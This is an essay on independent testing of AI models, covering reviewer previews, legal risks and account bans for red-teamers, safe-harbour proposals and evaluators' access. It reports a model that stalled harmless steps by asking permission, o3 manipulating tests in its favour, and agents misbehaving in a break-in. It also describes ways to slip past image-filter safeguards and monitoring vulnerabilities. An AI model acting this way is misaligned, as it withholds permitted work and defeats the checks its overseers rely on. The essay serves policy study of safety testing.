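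The FTC's endorsement guides are its interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. The FTC can take action against an endorser who hides a connection to a company, but it usually pursues the company. It is therefore unlikely to sue an individual reviewer, and companies have a reason to tell reviewers to disclose their connections.

Under the guides, a company may use an expert's or celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the person still holds the view, and a material change to the product is one reason to check. If a company films developers praising a preview and then changes the model substantially, it should ask them again before using the film. The guides put that duty on the advertiser, which knows about the change, rather than on the endorser.

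OpenAI pays influencers to promote ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*. This makes disclosure more important, because an unpaid reviewer who doesn't explain their arrangement with the developer can easily look like a paid promoter.

Browne explained much more in July 2026, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. *Burning $200K of GPT-5.6 inference across 67 agentic projects*, a summary of his video, records that he had used the model for about six weeks. He said that OpenAI hadn't paid for the coverage, that he still paid full price for his own $200 plan, and that the video wasn't a review. He listed what he hadn't tested or didn't know, including two of the three versions of the model, the price and the usage limits, and said he had recorded the video before reading anyone else's opinion.

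Browne estimated that he had used between $180,000 and $240,000 worth of computing. Six weeks on a $200 monthly plan costs about $300, so somebody else, most likely OpenAI, presumably bore nearly all of the cost. Viewers might care about that as much as they would about a fee, and they could take it into account because Browne gave the figure.

### Two launches in 2026

Early reactions to GPT-5.6 were mostly positive, but Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) warned that many of the most enthusiastic came from OpenAI employees and that there was little independent review. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 was "quite a bit better" than GPT-5.6 on almost every task he had tried. Every, a media company that reviews AI tools, preferred GPT-5.6 for collaboration and Fable for work it wanted to delegate completely, as quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big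 launch — and bigger departure*. The column opened by disclosing that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, and called launch day the worst day to evaluate a model.

In November the early reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra had the opposite problem from Browne's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects and promised "a new standard for professional work". Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* that most of the well-known commentators who had tried Astra early were scathing. Shumer called Astra and the cheaper Sol "essentially unusable", mainly because they kept prompting for permission to take harmless steps such as downloading a file. He had decided not to publish a full review, but his followers talked him into it. Mollick found Astra frustrating, though it did well when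 he asked it to build a simulated ride in a space elevator.

Thibault Sottiaux, a product lead at OpenAI, replied that the reviewers had received the model "a while ago" and that his team had made many changes in the last three or four days. He was fairly sure that nobody had retested it. Dan Shipper, an entrepreneur who had called the release disappointing, answered that his company had been testing during those days. He said that he could find no message from OpenAI about changes, and that his team would have started over if it had known.

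These accounts are compatible if OpenAI changed the model without telling Shipper's team, whether or not the new version reached them. But the late changes probably explain only part of the bad reviews. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the day after the launch, that OpenAI accepted that the experience of using the models could improve. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback on Astra was still negative. He thought it was very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wanted, and several early reviewers had made similar complaints.

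### What reviewers can fairly be blamed for

Critics are right that a preview can mislead buyers even if every reviewer is honest. The company decides who gets the model, when they get it and when they can talk about it. Many people will see the first verdicts and never look for corrections. Misled buyers can lose more than the price of a subscription. Just after GPT-5's launch, Hylak said that "everyone" had swapped it into their products in place of Anthropic's Claude without making the other adjustments it needed. Any who relied on a glowing review may have made their products worse for their own customers.

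Shumer preferred Anthropic's model in July and still got early access to OpenAI's Astra in November. This is some evidence that reviewers don't have to flatter OpenAI to be invited back, but one well-known investor's experience may not be typical.

It is unfair to blame reviewers for changes they didn't know about. Browne couldn't have tested a ChatGPT router that malfunctioned on launch day, and Shipper couldn't have asked for a new version if nobody told him there was one. The company had the information in both cases. Praise for a preview also helps sell its finished product, and the company can dismiss criticism as out of date.

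Reviewers are still responsible for how confident they sound. Someone who has used an unfinished model for two weeks can say which version, tools and tasks they tried. Browne's first verdict on GPT-5 was risky because he was so sure of it, even if he described what he saw accurately. Calling him a shill was unfair without evidence that he had hidden payment or said something he didn't believe, but his viewers had good reason to ask why their GPT-5 was so much worse than his.

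## Legal risk and account bans

An AI company can close the account of someone who breaks its model, and it may have grounds to sue. The risk to a tester depends mainly on whether the company agreed to the test.

Invited testers mainly risk breaching their contract, usually by revealing something their NDA covers. Uninvited testers have usually accepted only the standard terms of service. Those terms often forbid the test itself, so the company can say the testers never had permission to run it.

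### What a company could claim

The simplest claim a company can bring against a tester is breach of contract. A customer who does something the company's usage policy prohibits also breaks the terms of service, which let the company close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited many standard ways of finding flaws, including jailbreaks.

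A company would rarely find it worthwhile to sue over a harmless test, because it would have to show what the test cost it. The wording of its terms can still frighten people. The image generator Midjourney warned customers that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher who asks for a famous film character to see whether the model copies it might well wonder if that warning applies to them.

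Computer-misuse law is more alarming because it carries criminal penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. An invited tester is fairly safe while staying within the agreed scope. A tester with permission to jailbreak a chatbot would exceed that scope by probing the company's payroll system.

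It is less clear whether the CFAA covers an uninvited tester who types a clever prompt into an account they pay for. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly. It held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job gave him access to the database. By that reasoning, a customer who uses their own account for a forbidden purpose probably isn't hacking. The argument is weaker if the company has closed the account and the customer opens another.

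The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy is reassuring for someone who finds a way to read other users' chats, but less so for someone who tests whether a model invents facts about Muslims, because that isn't obviously security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

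Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the copy protection on a DVD. An AI model is software, and software can be copyrighted. If a model's safety filter counts as a lock, a jailbreak might count as bypassing it. The company could then sue, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime.

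Companies have used such laws against ordinary security researchers. For AI, the nearest example that Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's response to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. But the Times was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, and the paper doesn't report that any AI company has sued a good-faith safety researcher under the CFAA, Section 1201 or its terms of service.

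Invited testers seem to have had a similar experience. OpenAI withdrew Labenz's and Elwes's access, but neither mentions a lawsuit over how they used it.

### The evidence of bans

Account bans, by contrast, have happened. The 2024 paper, by 23 researchers, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the anonymity of those suspended, so outsiders can't check whether each test was as responsible as the tester thought.

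The exception is Reid Southen, a film artist who, with the psychologist Gary Marcus, showed that Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or a stated reason. It gave no refunds, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so its best-documented ban comes from someone campaigning against bans, though that doesn't make his report less credible.

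For a professional language model researcher, the disruption from an account ban can matter much more than the lost subscription. The researcher may need the same account for three other projects, and losing it over one risky experiment would hold up all of them.

Longpre and colleagues describe how researchers adapt to these risks. Some wait for another researcher to go first, then copy whatever went unpunished. Others choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or tell only a few friends what they found. Much of the research concentrates on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone can download and run them without an account that a company could close. A flaw in a closed model with many more users may therefore get less attention than it deserves.

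These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone who avoided the work altogether, so it can't show how many people the fear of a ban has deterred. The sample also doesn't show that bans were common. The paper notes that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, although many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

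### Tim Boucher's suspension

Tim Boucher, the artist and blogger who had wondered why anyone joined the Sora programme, gives one detailed account of a ban. He also works in online trust and safety, which involves keeping abuse off internet platforms. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement for the US Copyright Office, he describes finding a serious flaw in a major image generator that he doesn't name.

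The generator's latest version could produce seemingly unlimited non-consensual nude images, against the company's own rules. Its filters caught obvious requests but missed innocent-sounding substitutes. Boucher worried that people could upload a photograph of someone they knew and get fake nudes of that person.

Boucher wanted to report the problem, but the company had no bug bounty, disclosure programme or private contact for such reports. So he published his findings online, though he knew this might break the terms of service. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, with no explanation or chance to appeal. A second journalist soon found that the generator still had the flaw.

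By Boucher's account, the company suspended him after the press coverage, not after his original post, which suggests that it did so because he talked about the images. Only his side is public, though, and the company might say that it suspended him for making them.

Boucher lost one account to the ban, but he stopped the research altogether because he feared breaking the law. He needed a second account to check whether the company had repaired the flaw, and he had come to believe that opening one might violate the DMCA by circumventing his suspension. He wrote that he wouldn't have published at all had he known about that risk, and that he was now extremely reluctant to do similar work on any platform. He doesn't mention any threat to sue him.

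### What the Copyright Office decided

Boucher was supporting a request for an exemption from the ban on bypassing technical locks. Every three years the Copyright Office reviews the ban and recommends temporary exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress can grant. Security researchers already had one. In the review that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection for researchers, wanted it to cover other harmful output too.

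The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included a trade association for app developers and the bodies responsible for copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The copy-protection bodies objected only to an exemption that would let people bypass AI built into copy protection.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the research socially important but recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian refused it. The Office concluded that the obstacle to the research was the companies' terms of service and how they enforced them, not Section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not stop the companies from closing accounts.

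This was better news for testers than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, lists three common techniques that the Office said do not, by themselves, violate Section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

The second was what Boucher had been afraid to do. If a company threatened him under Section 1201 for opening another account, he could now cite the Copyright Office. He would still be breaking the company's terms, and the company could close the new account as soon as it noticed. A court could also disagree with the Office, whereas a formal exemption would have given him firmer protection. The Center warns that testers may still be liable under the CFAA, and under Section 1201 if they break encryption for research unrelated to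 security.

The next review is under way, and petitions were due in August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repairs. The exemption for good-faith security research is listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it will probably continue until October 2030.

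The Office can't give a researcher the right to keep an account, whatever it decides about new exemptions. Only the companies can grant that right, either voluntarily or because a legislature requires them to.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testing. Longpre and colleagues proposed two and asked AI companies to adopt them voluntarily.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of service that forbade the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been done in good faith. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved that judgment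 for themselves in the promises they had already made to security researchers, so either could withdraw its protection from a researcher who embarrassed it.

Under the technical safe harbour, which covers accounts, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers. It wouldn't restrict research for being against its interests, and it would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Without these commitments, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still end the research by closing the researcher's account.

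Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers for the technical safe harbour. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan to give independent researchers access to data from its social networks.

The other way is to review bans after they happen. Researchers would register a project in advance with their names, institution, account key, timetable and any forbidden subjects they meant to explore. When the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check that the institution was recognised, that the forbidden requests fitted the plan and that the researcher had followed the reporting rules. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally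 to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had put in scope and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a flaw exposed somebody else's private data, they would stop, report it and delete every copy of the data.

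The paper's comparison of company policies shows how far the industry was from this in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking requests | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
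| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allowed stress tests if the tester reported harmful output | No | No | No |

OpenAI's entry would have been worse a few months earlier, before the company saw a draft of the proposal and added research on model safety to its exemptions. The change is some evidence that asking companies for exemptions works. The authors still found the scope ambiguous, and OpenAI did not reply when they emailed to ask which research its usage policy exempted.

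### Whether bad actors would claim protection

Companies have good reason to hesitate before offering a safe harbour, because a researcher's prompts can look just like a criminal's. If the safe harbour protected anybody who claimed to be doing research, everyone a company caught misusing its model would make that claim.

Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, whatever they called themselves. Anyone who sold a jailbreak, or never reported it, would have broken the rules and could not expect protection. The protection also would not legalize anything that is already against the law.

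This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour. A person planning a poisoning isn't deterred by a possible lawsuit over terms of service, so a company gives up very little by promising not to sue honest researchers. It can also decide afterwards, once it has the facts, whether someone kept to the rules.

The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because a ban can stop harm while it is happening. If staff delay banning a suspicious account for two days because its owner might be a researcher, a malicious owner has two more days to get harmful answers. Registration reduces this problem, since the company can suspend suspicious unregistered accounts immediately and call the university about registered ones. But a registered researcher could still be dishonest or have their access key stolen.

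Registration also leaves out some independent researchers. Boucher describes himself as one, and the paper's criteria ask whether an account belongs to a recognised institution. He would have had trouble with the reporting rules too, because he published before the company knew about the flaw, though he had no private way to report it. A company that wants researchers to report flaws before publishing has to give them a private way to do so, and it would be unfair to deny protection to someone who had none.

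A sensible compromise would set stricter conditions for more dangerous tests. Someone who tests a chatbot for political bias can do little harm and shouldn't need a university's approval, while a company can reasonably insist on vetting people before they try to extract instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI's biology bounty already works roughly like this, since applicants must be admitted before they start. The 2024 proposal concedes that it needed to engage more with counterarguments and that the trade-off between wider testing and misuse deserved more empirical study.

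### What companies and platforms promise now

The idea has since gained support outside the companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) took it to American policymakers, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet research on AI safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators to make the industry more transparent. The report's recommendations were not legally binding, and its endorsement was not entirely independent, because several people who wrote the 2024 proposal also worked on it.

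Company promises to outside testers still often cover only security research. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to look for vulnerabilities and report them. IBM (2025) promises to support people who test in good faith for "a security flaw or vulnerability", a definition close to the Justice Department's. That definition would easily cover a tester who stole a password through a chatbot, but a tester who showed that the same chatbot gave worse medical advice to women would have to argue that this was a security flaw.

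In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, announced a framework meant to close that gap (HackerOne, 2026). Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor sets out standard authorisation and legal protections for people who test AI systems. CyberScoop reported that it covers AI safety and other unintended behaviour, and that HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, said it builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the company's earlier safe harbour for security research.

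HackerOne's earlier promise, *Safe Harbor*, excludes research done for extortion, and researchers are supposed to ask first if they think something might be out of bounds. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, they are supposed to look to common practice in security research, which is better for the researcher than letting the company decide alone. But security researchers have had decades to develop common practice, while people who test models for bias or dangerous advice have had only a few years, so either side has less established practice to cite there.

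HackerOne can't make AI companies adopt its standard, so a tester has to check what the particular company has promised and whether that promise protects against account bans as well as lawsuits.

Testers who don't trust a company's promise might prefer to report a flaw anonymously, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that only three of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws accepted anonymous reports. Developers, security agencies and incident databases ran these systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues also built a form that doesn't require a name and can send one report to several companies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. *FLARE-AI* still calls safe harbours essential, because a better form doesn't settle whether the person filling it in has broken the law.

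### Tests for child sexual abuse imagery

The legal risk is worst when testers check whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. A tester normally proves a flaw by saving the output and sending it to the company, but these images may be illegal to make, keep or send.

*FLARE-AI* classes these as strict-liability cases, in which a person can be guilty without intending any harm. Of the 12 reporting systems it examined, only the AI Incident Database's gave reporters guidance on such material, though Google directed people to a separate process for illegal content. *FLARE-AI*'s own form starts with a question about it. Anyone who answers yes is directed to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through the form.

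An invitation from the company offers testers limited protection, because a company can waive its own right to sue but can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. This is why Longpre and colleagues limited their legal safe harbour to civil claims. They warned that in some places even asking a model for certain images can be illegal, including for red teamers. They recommended that governments issue clear guidance and create their own safe harbours where appropriate, and thought a reliable safe harbour might require legislation.

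Britain has passed a law to allow testing of whether AI models can generate child abuse images. Previously, AI developers could be criminally liable for making and possessing such images even to test their own safeguards, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). In practice, the authorities could remove images only after somebody had made and shared them. The same article cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery. It recorded 92 images of children under three in 2025, up from five the year before.

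In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" examine AI models before release, though some campaigners wanted the proposal to go further (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill in the House of Lords later that month (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). They became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

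The Act lets a minister make regulations that authorise particular people or organisations, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, and give them a defence to the relevant offences. Other testers don't get this defence, even if they test responsibly. The Act also makes it a crime to possess a model built or adapted to produce these images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers can permit relevant organisations to hold such a model to find out what it can do. Without that permission, a charity that downloaded one to study it could commit an offence even if it generated no images.

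American law gives testers less to rely on. The federal ban covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. It has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or hands them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is a poor fit for a tester, who may need hundreds of attempts to learn how often a model fails. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't solve this, since it concerns charges under the CFAA.

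If a tester in the United States asks a model for an illegal image and it refuses, the tester can record the refusal. If the model complies, the tester may be left in possession of the image, so testing a more dangerous model carries more legal risk. A company that takes legal advice may decide not to run the test, and then learn about the flaw from its customers.

The British approach addresses the worry about bad actors by choosing the testers in advance. This would be too restrictive for most research, but it makes sense for images that do harm by existing, because a later review can't undo the harm. The approach doesn't protect a person who tests alone. Boucher was looking for nude images and could not know what the generator would show him. If someone in one of them had looked like a child, he could have faced prosecution in either country for saving the picture as evidence.

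## Losing access, contracts or funding after unwelcome findings

A safe harbour can stop a company from suing a tester or closing an account, but it doesn't oblige the company to give that tester access to its next model. Until release, the company alone decides who sees the model. If it dislikes an evaluator's last report, it can choose a different one next time without breaking an agreement or giving a reason.

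### Telling a snub from an ordinary choice

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to test an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their best models for download, so an evaluator they stopped inviting would have to wait for the public release and test it with the same access as any other customer.

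Outsiders can't tell from a list of reports like this whether a company has punished anyone. METR did other work with Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026, including the test of its monitoring system, but the list has no report on an Anthropic model from that period, which could suggest a falling-out.

Random exclusions can also look like snubs. If a company picked half of its eligible testers at random for each new model, each tester would have a one-in-four chance of missing the next two rounds, whether they had criticized the company or praised it.

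A company with more evaluators to choose from can replace a critic more easily. OpenAI has worked with a growing range of organisations since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. This is good for safety, since few groups are expert in all those areas. But it also means OpenAI could drop one group and still truthfully say publicly that independent experts had tested the model.

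### How reports could soften without a threat

Suppose an evaluator thinks a company ran too few tests before a launch. In its report, the evaluator could call the testing inadequate or recommend further testing to increase confidence. Both are defensible, but the second is less likely to annoy the company. If the evaluator's plans for next year depend on access to the company's next model, its staff may choose the milder wording without anyone at the company asking them to, and perhaps without realizing it.

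The same worry can affect which questions an evaluator asks. The evaluator might propose a study that the company's own researchers would find useful and put off one that could embarrass the company. Readers of the finished report would not know that the evaluator had considered the other study.

Reports can also become milder even when every evaluator writes what it thinks. Some evaluators use stricter methods or need more evidence before they will call a model safe. If the company tends to invite less strict evaluators back, the published reports will become more favourable over the years without any evaluator changing its mind.

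Evaluators also have reasons to be tough. An organisation that called a model safe shortly before the model caused a disaster would lose much of its reputation and probably its donors. METR's donors presumably give because they want somebody to scrutinise AI companies. It is therefore hard to say whether evaluators soften their reports overall, or by how much.

The most direct evidence of whether companies drop evaluators over unwelcome findings would be their internal messages about whom to invite, which a court or Congress could demand. Successive drafts of a report would show whether the evaluator had weakened its conclusions, though not why. METR, for example, has published both versions of one review of Anthropic. Researchers could also check whether companies invite evaluators back less often after critical reports than after favourable ones, but they would need records of dozens of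 invitations, including those that never led to a publication.

Another approach would be to have two organisations judge the same evidence, where only one of them needs the company's goodwill. If the dependent one were consistently milder, that would suggest its dependence was softening its judgements. Comparing existing reports wouldn't work as well. An evaluator without the company's help usually sees less, and could be harsher for that reason alone.

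A regular schedule would make exclusion easier to spot. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies periodically instead of waiting for each new model. If a company took part twice and then dropped out, people would ask why. They don't ask why a particular red teamer is missing from a release, because nobody expects the same one to test every release.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

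On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were employees, not external testers, but two of them said that OpenAI had objected to their dealings with outside evaluators. Both had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

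Korbak said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave him nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. He recalled being told in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. This required a lot of contact with outsiders. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed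 sensitive details from anything he shared.

Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Although her account doesn't involve evaluators, she thought the message to remaining staff from the three dismissals was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

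On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also said that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had to follow rules that kept changing. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with them.

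OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), OpenAI also mentioned a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in an internal memo a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

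OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. An early report, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), also said that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

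It is impossible to tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and employers often have legal reasons to keep such evidence private. If OpenAI wanted to discourage contact with evaluators, it is unclear why it dismissed Wang at the same time. If the three had broken different rules, a single broad investigation could explain why they all left in the same week. METR knows what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have been bound by confidentiality, thought the dispute was none of its business, or wanted to protect its negotiations with OpenAI. An evaluator that didn't need OpenAI's permission to do its work would not have had that last reason to keep quiet.

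### What the dismissals could mean for outside evaluators

The dismissals affect external testers only indirectly, through what employees are willing to tell them. Evaluators who are new to a company don't know which records exist or which experiments went badly. Sydney Von Arx, the critic of OpenAI's new programme, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees who fear for their jobs may answer only the exact question, and evaluators may never learn what else they should have asked.

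This matters more because companies control most of the other evidence. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face is a partial exception, since METR drew its own conclusions, but it could do so only because OpenAI had given it access.

The arrangements OpenAI announced in November limit conversations between its employees and Apollo's embedded evaluators. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this doesn't help employees who want to warn Apollo without the company knowing, and those employees have the most reason to fear dismissal.

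Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules are restrictive, but they may make some conversations easier. Korbak and colleagues had asked for clear rules, and an employee on the approved list can now cite it if a manager asks why they were talking to Apollo.

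Nobody has shown that the dismissals led to these restrictions. OpenAI was already negotiating for more control over evaluators' work, and might have asked for the same terms even if Korbak had still been there.

### What happened to evaluators after they criticised a company

Labenz, the Sora protesters and Boucher all lost access after speaking out, but in each case the company could cite a leak or a breach of its rules. None of these cases shows a company punishing someone who reported an unwelcome finding through the agreed channels.

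In August 2021, in a clearer case of lost access, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. Facebook said that their data collection violated users' privacy and that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. The agency publicly contradicted the second claim, saying that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. This removed one of Facebook's excuses, though it didn't prove that Facebook wanted to silence the researchers. When an AI company cuts off an evaluator, there is usually no regulator in a position to check its explanation.

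METR's history with OpenAI is the best evidence against a general pattern of retaliation. In April 2025 METR complained publicly about having had little time to test o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had also found o3 inclined to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety, but METR was testing GPT-5 for the company by August.

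In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had given it the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) warned readers that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it chose to handle the data. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. This is good evidence that OpenAI will approve some awkward findings, but any it refused to approve would remain secret.

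METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in followed in late August and described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. In October METR reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. On November 16, less than seven weeks after news of the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

METR plans to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The work includes looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

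OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, which the three researchers had feared it would do. They also feared that METR would get narrower access, and that is harder to judge. Mowshowitz argues that the deal falls well short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. But METR will be able to query versions of a model from different stages of its training, which it couldn't do with the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

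METR may also be a special case. If OpenAI had dropped it in November, the three researchers' warning would have come true, and journalists would have quickly reported it. A little-known red teamer lacks that protection, because OpenAI could leave one off the next project without any press coverage.

### Contracts and donations

There seems to be no public case of an AI company ending an evaluator's contract, or a donor withdrawing a grant, because of an unwelcome finding. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a client can let a contract expire instead of ending it, and an evaluator hoping to find another client has little reason to publicise the loss.

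The risk depends on how easily an evaluator could replace the lost funding. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. But he also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such a company could probably survive losing one client. A small nonprofit that has hired three people for one company's project might have to dismiss them if the company cancelled it.

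An evaluator that refuses a company's money can't lose it over unwelcome findings, but may depend more on donors. Transluce's donors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Without any decision by the companies, these donors might stop giving after an embarrassing report, though they might also welcome criticism of their employers.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Most were written for employees, so they often don't cover external testers. The table compares California's main law on frontier AI, the European Union's general whistleblower directive and a bill in the US Congress.

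| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force, and extended to the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | US bill, introduced in May 2025 |
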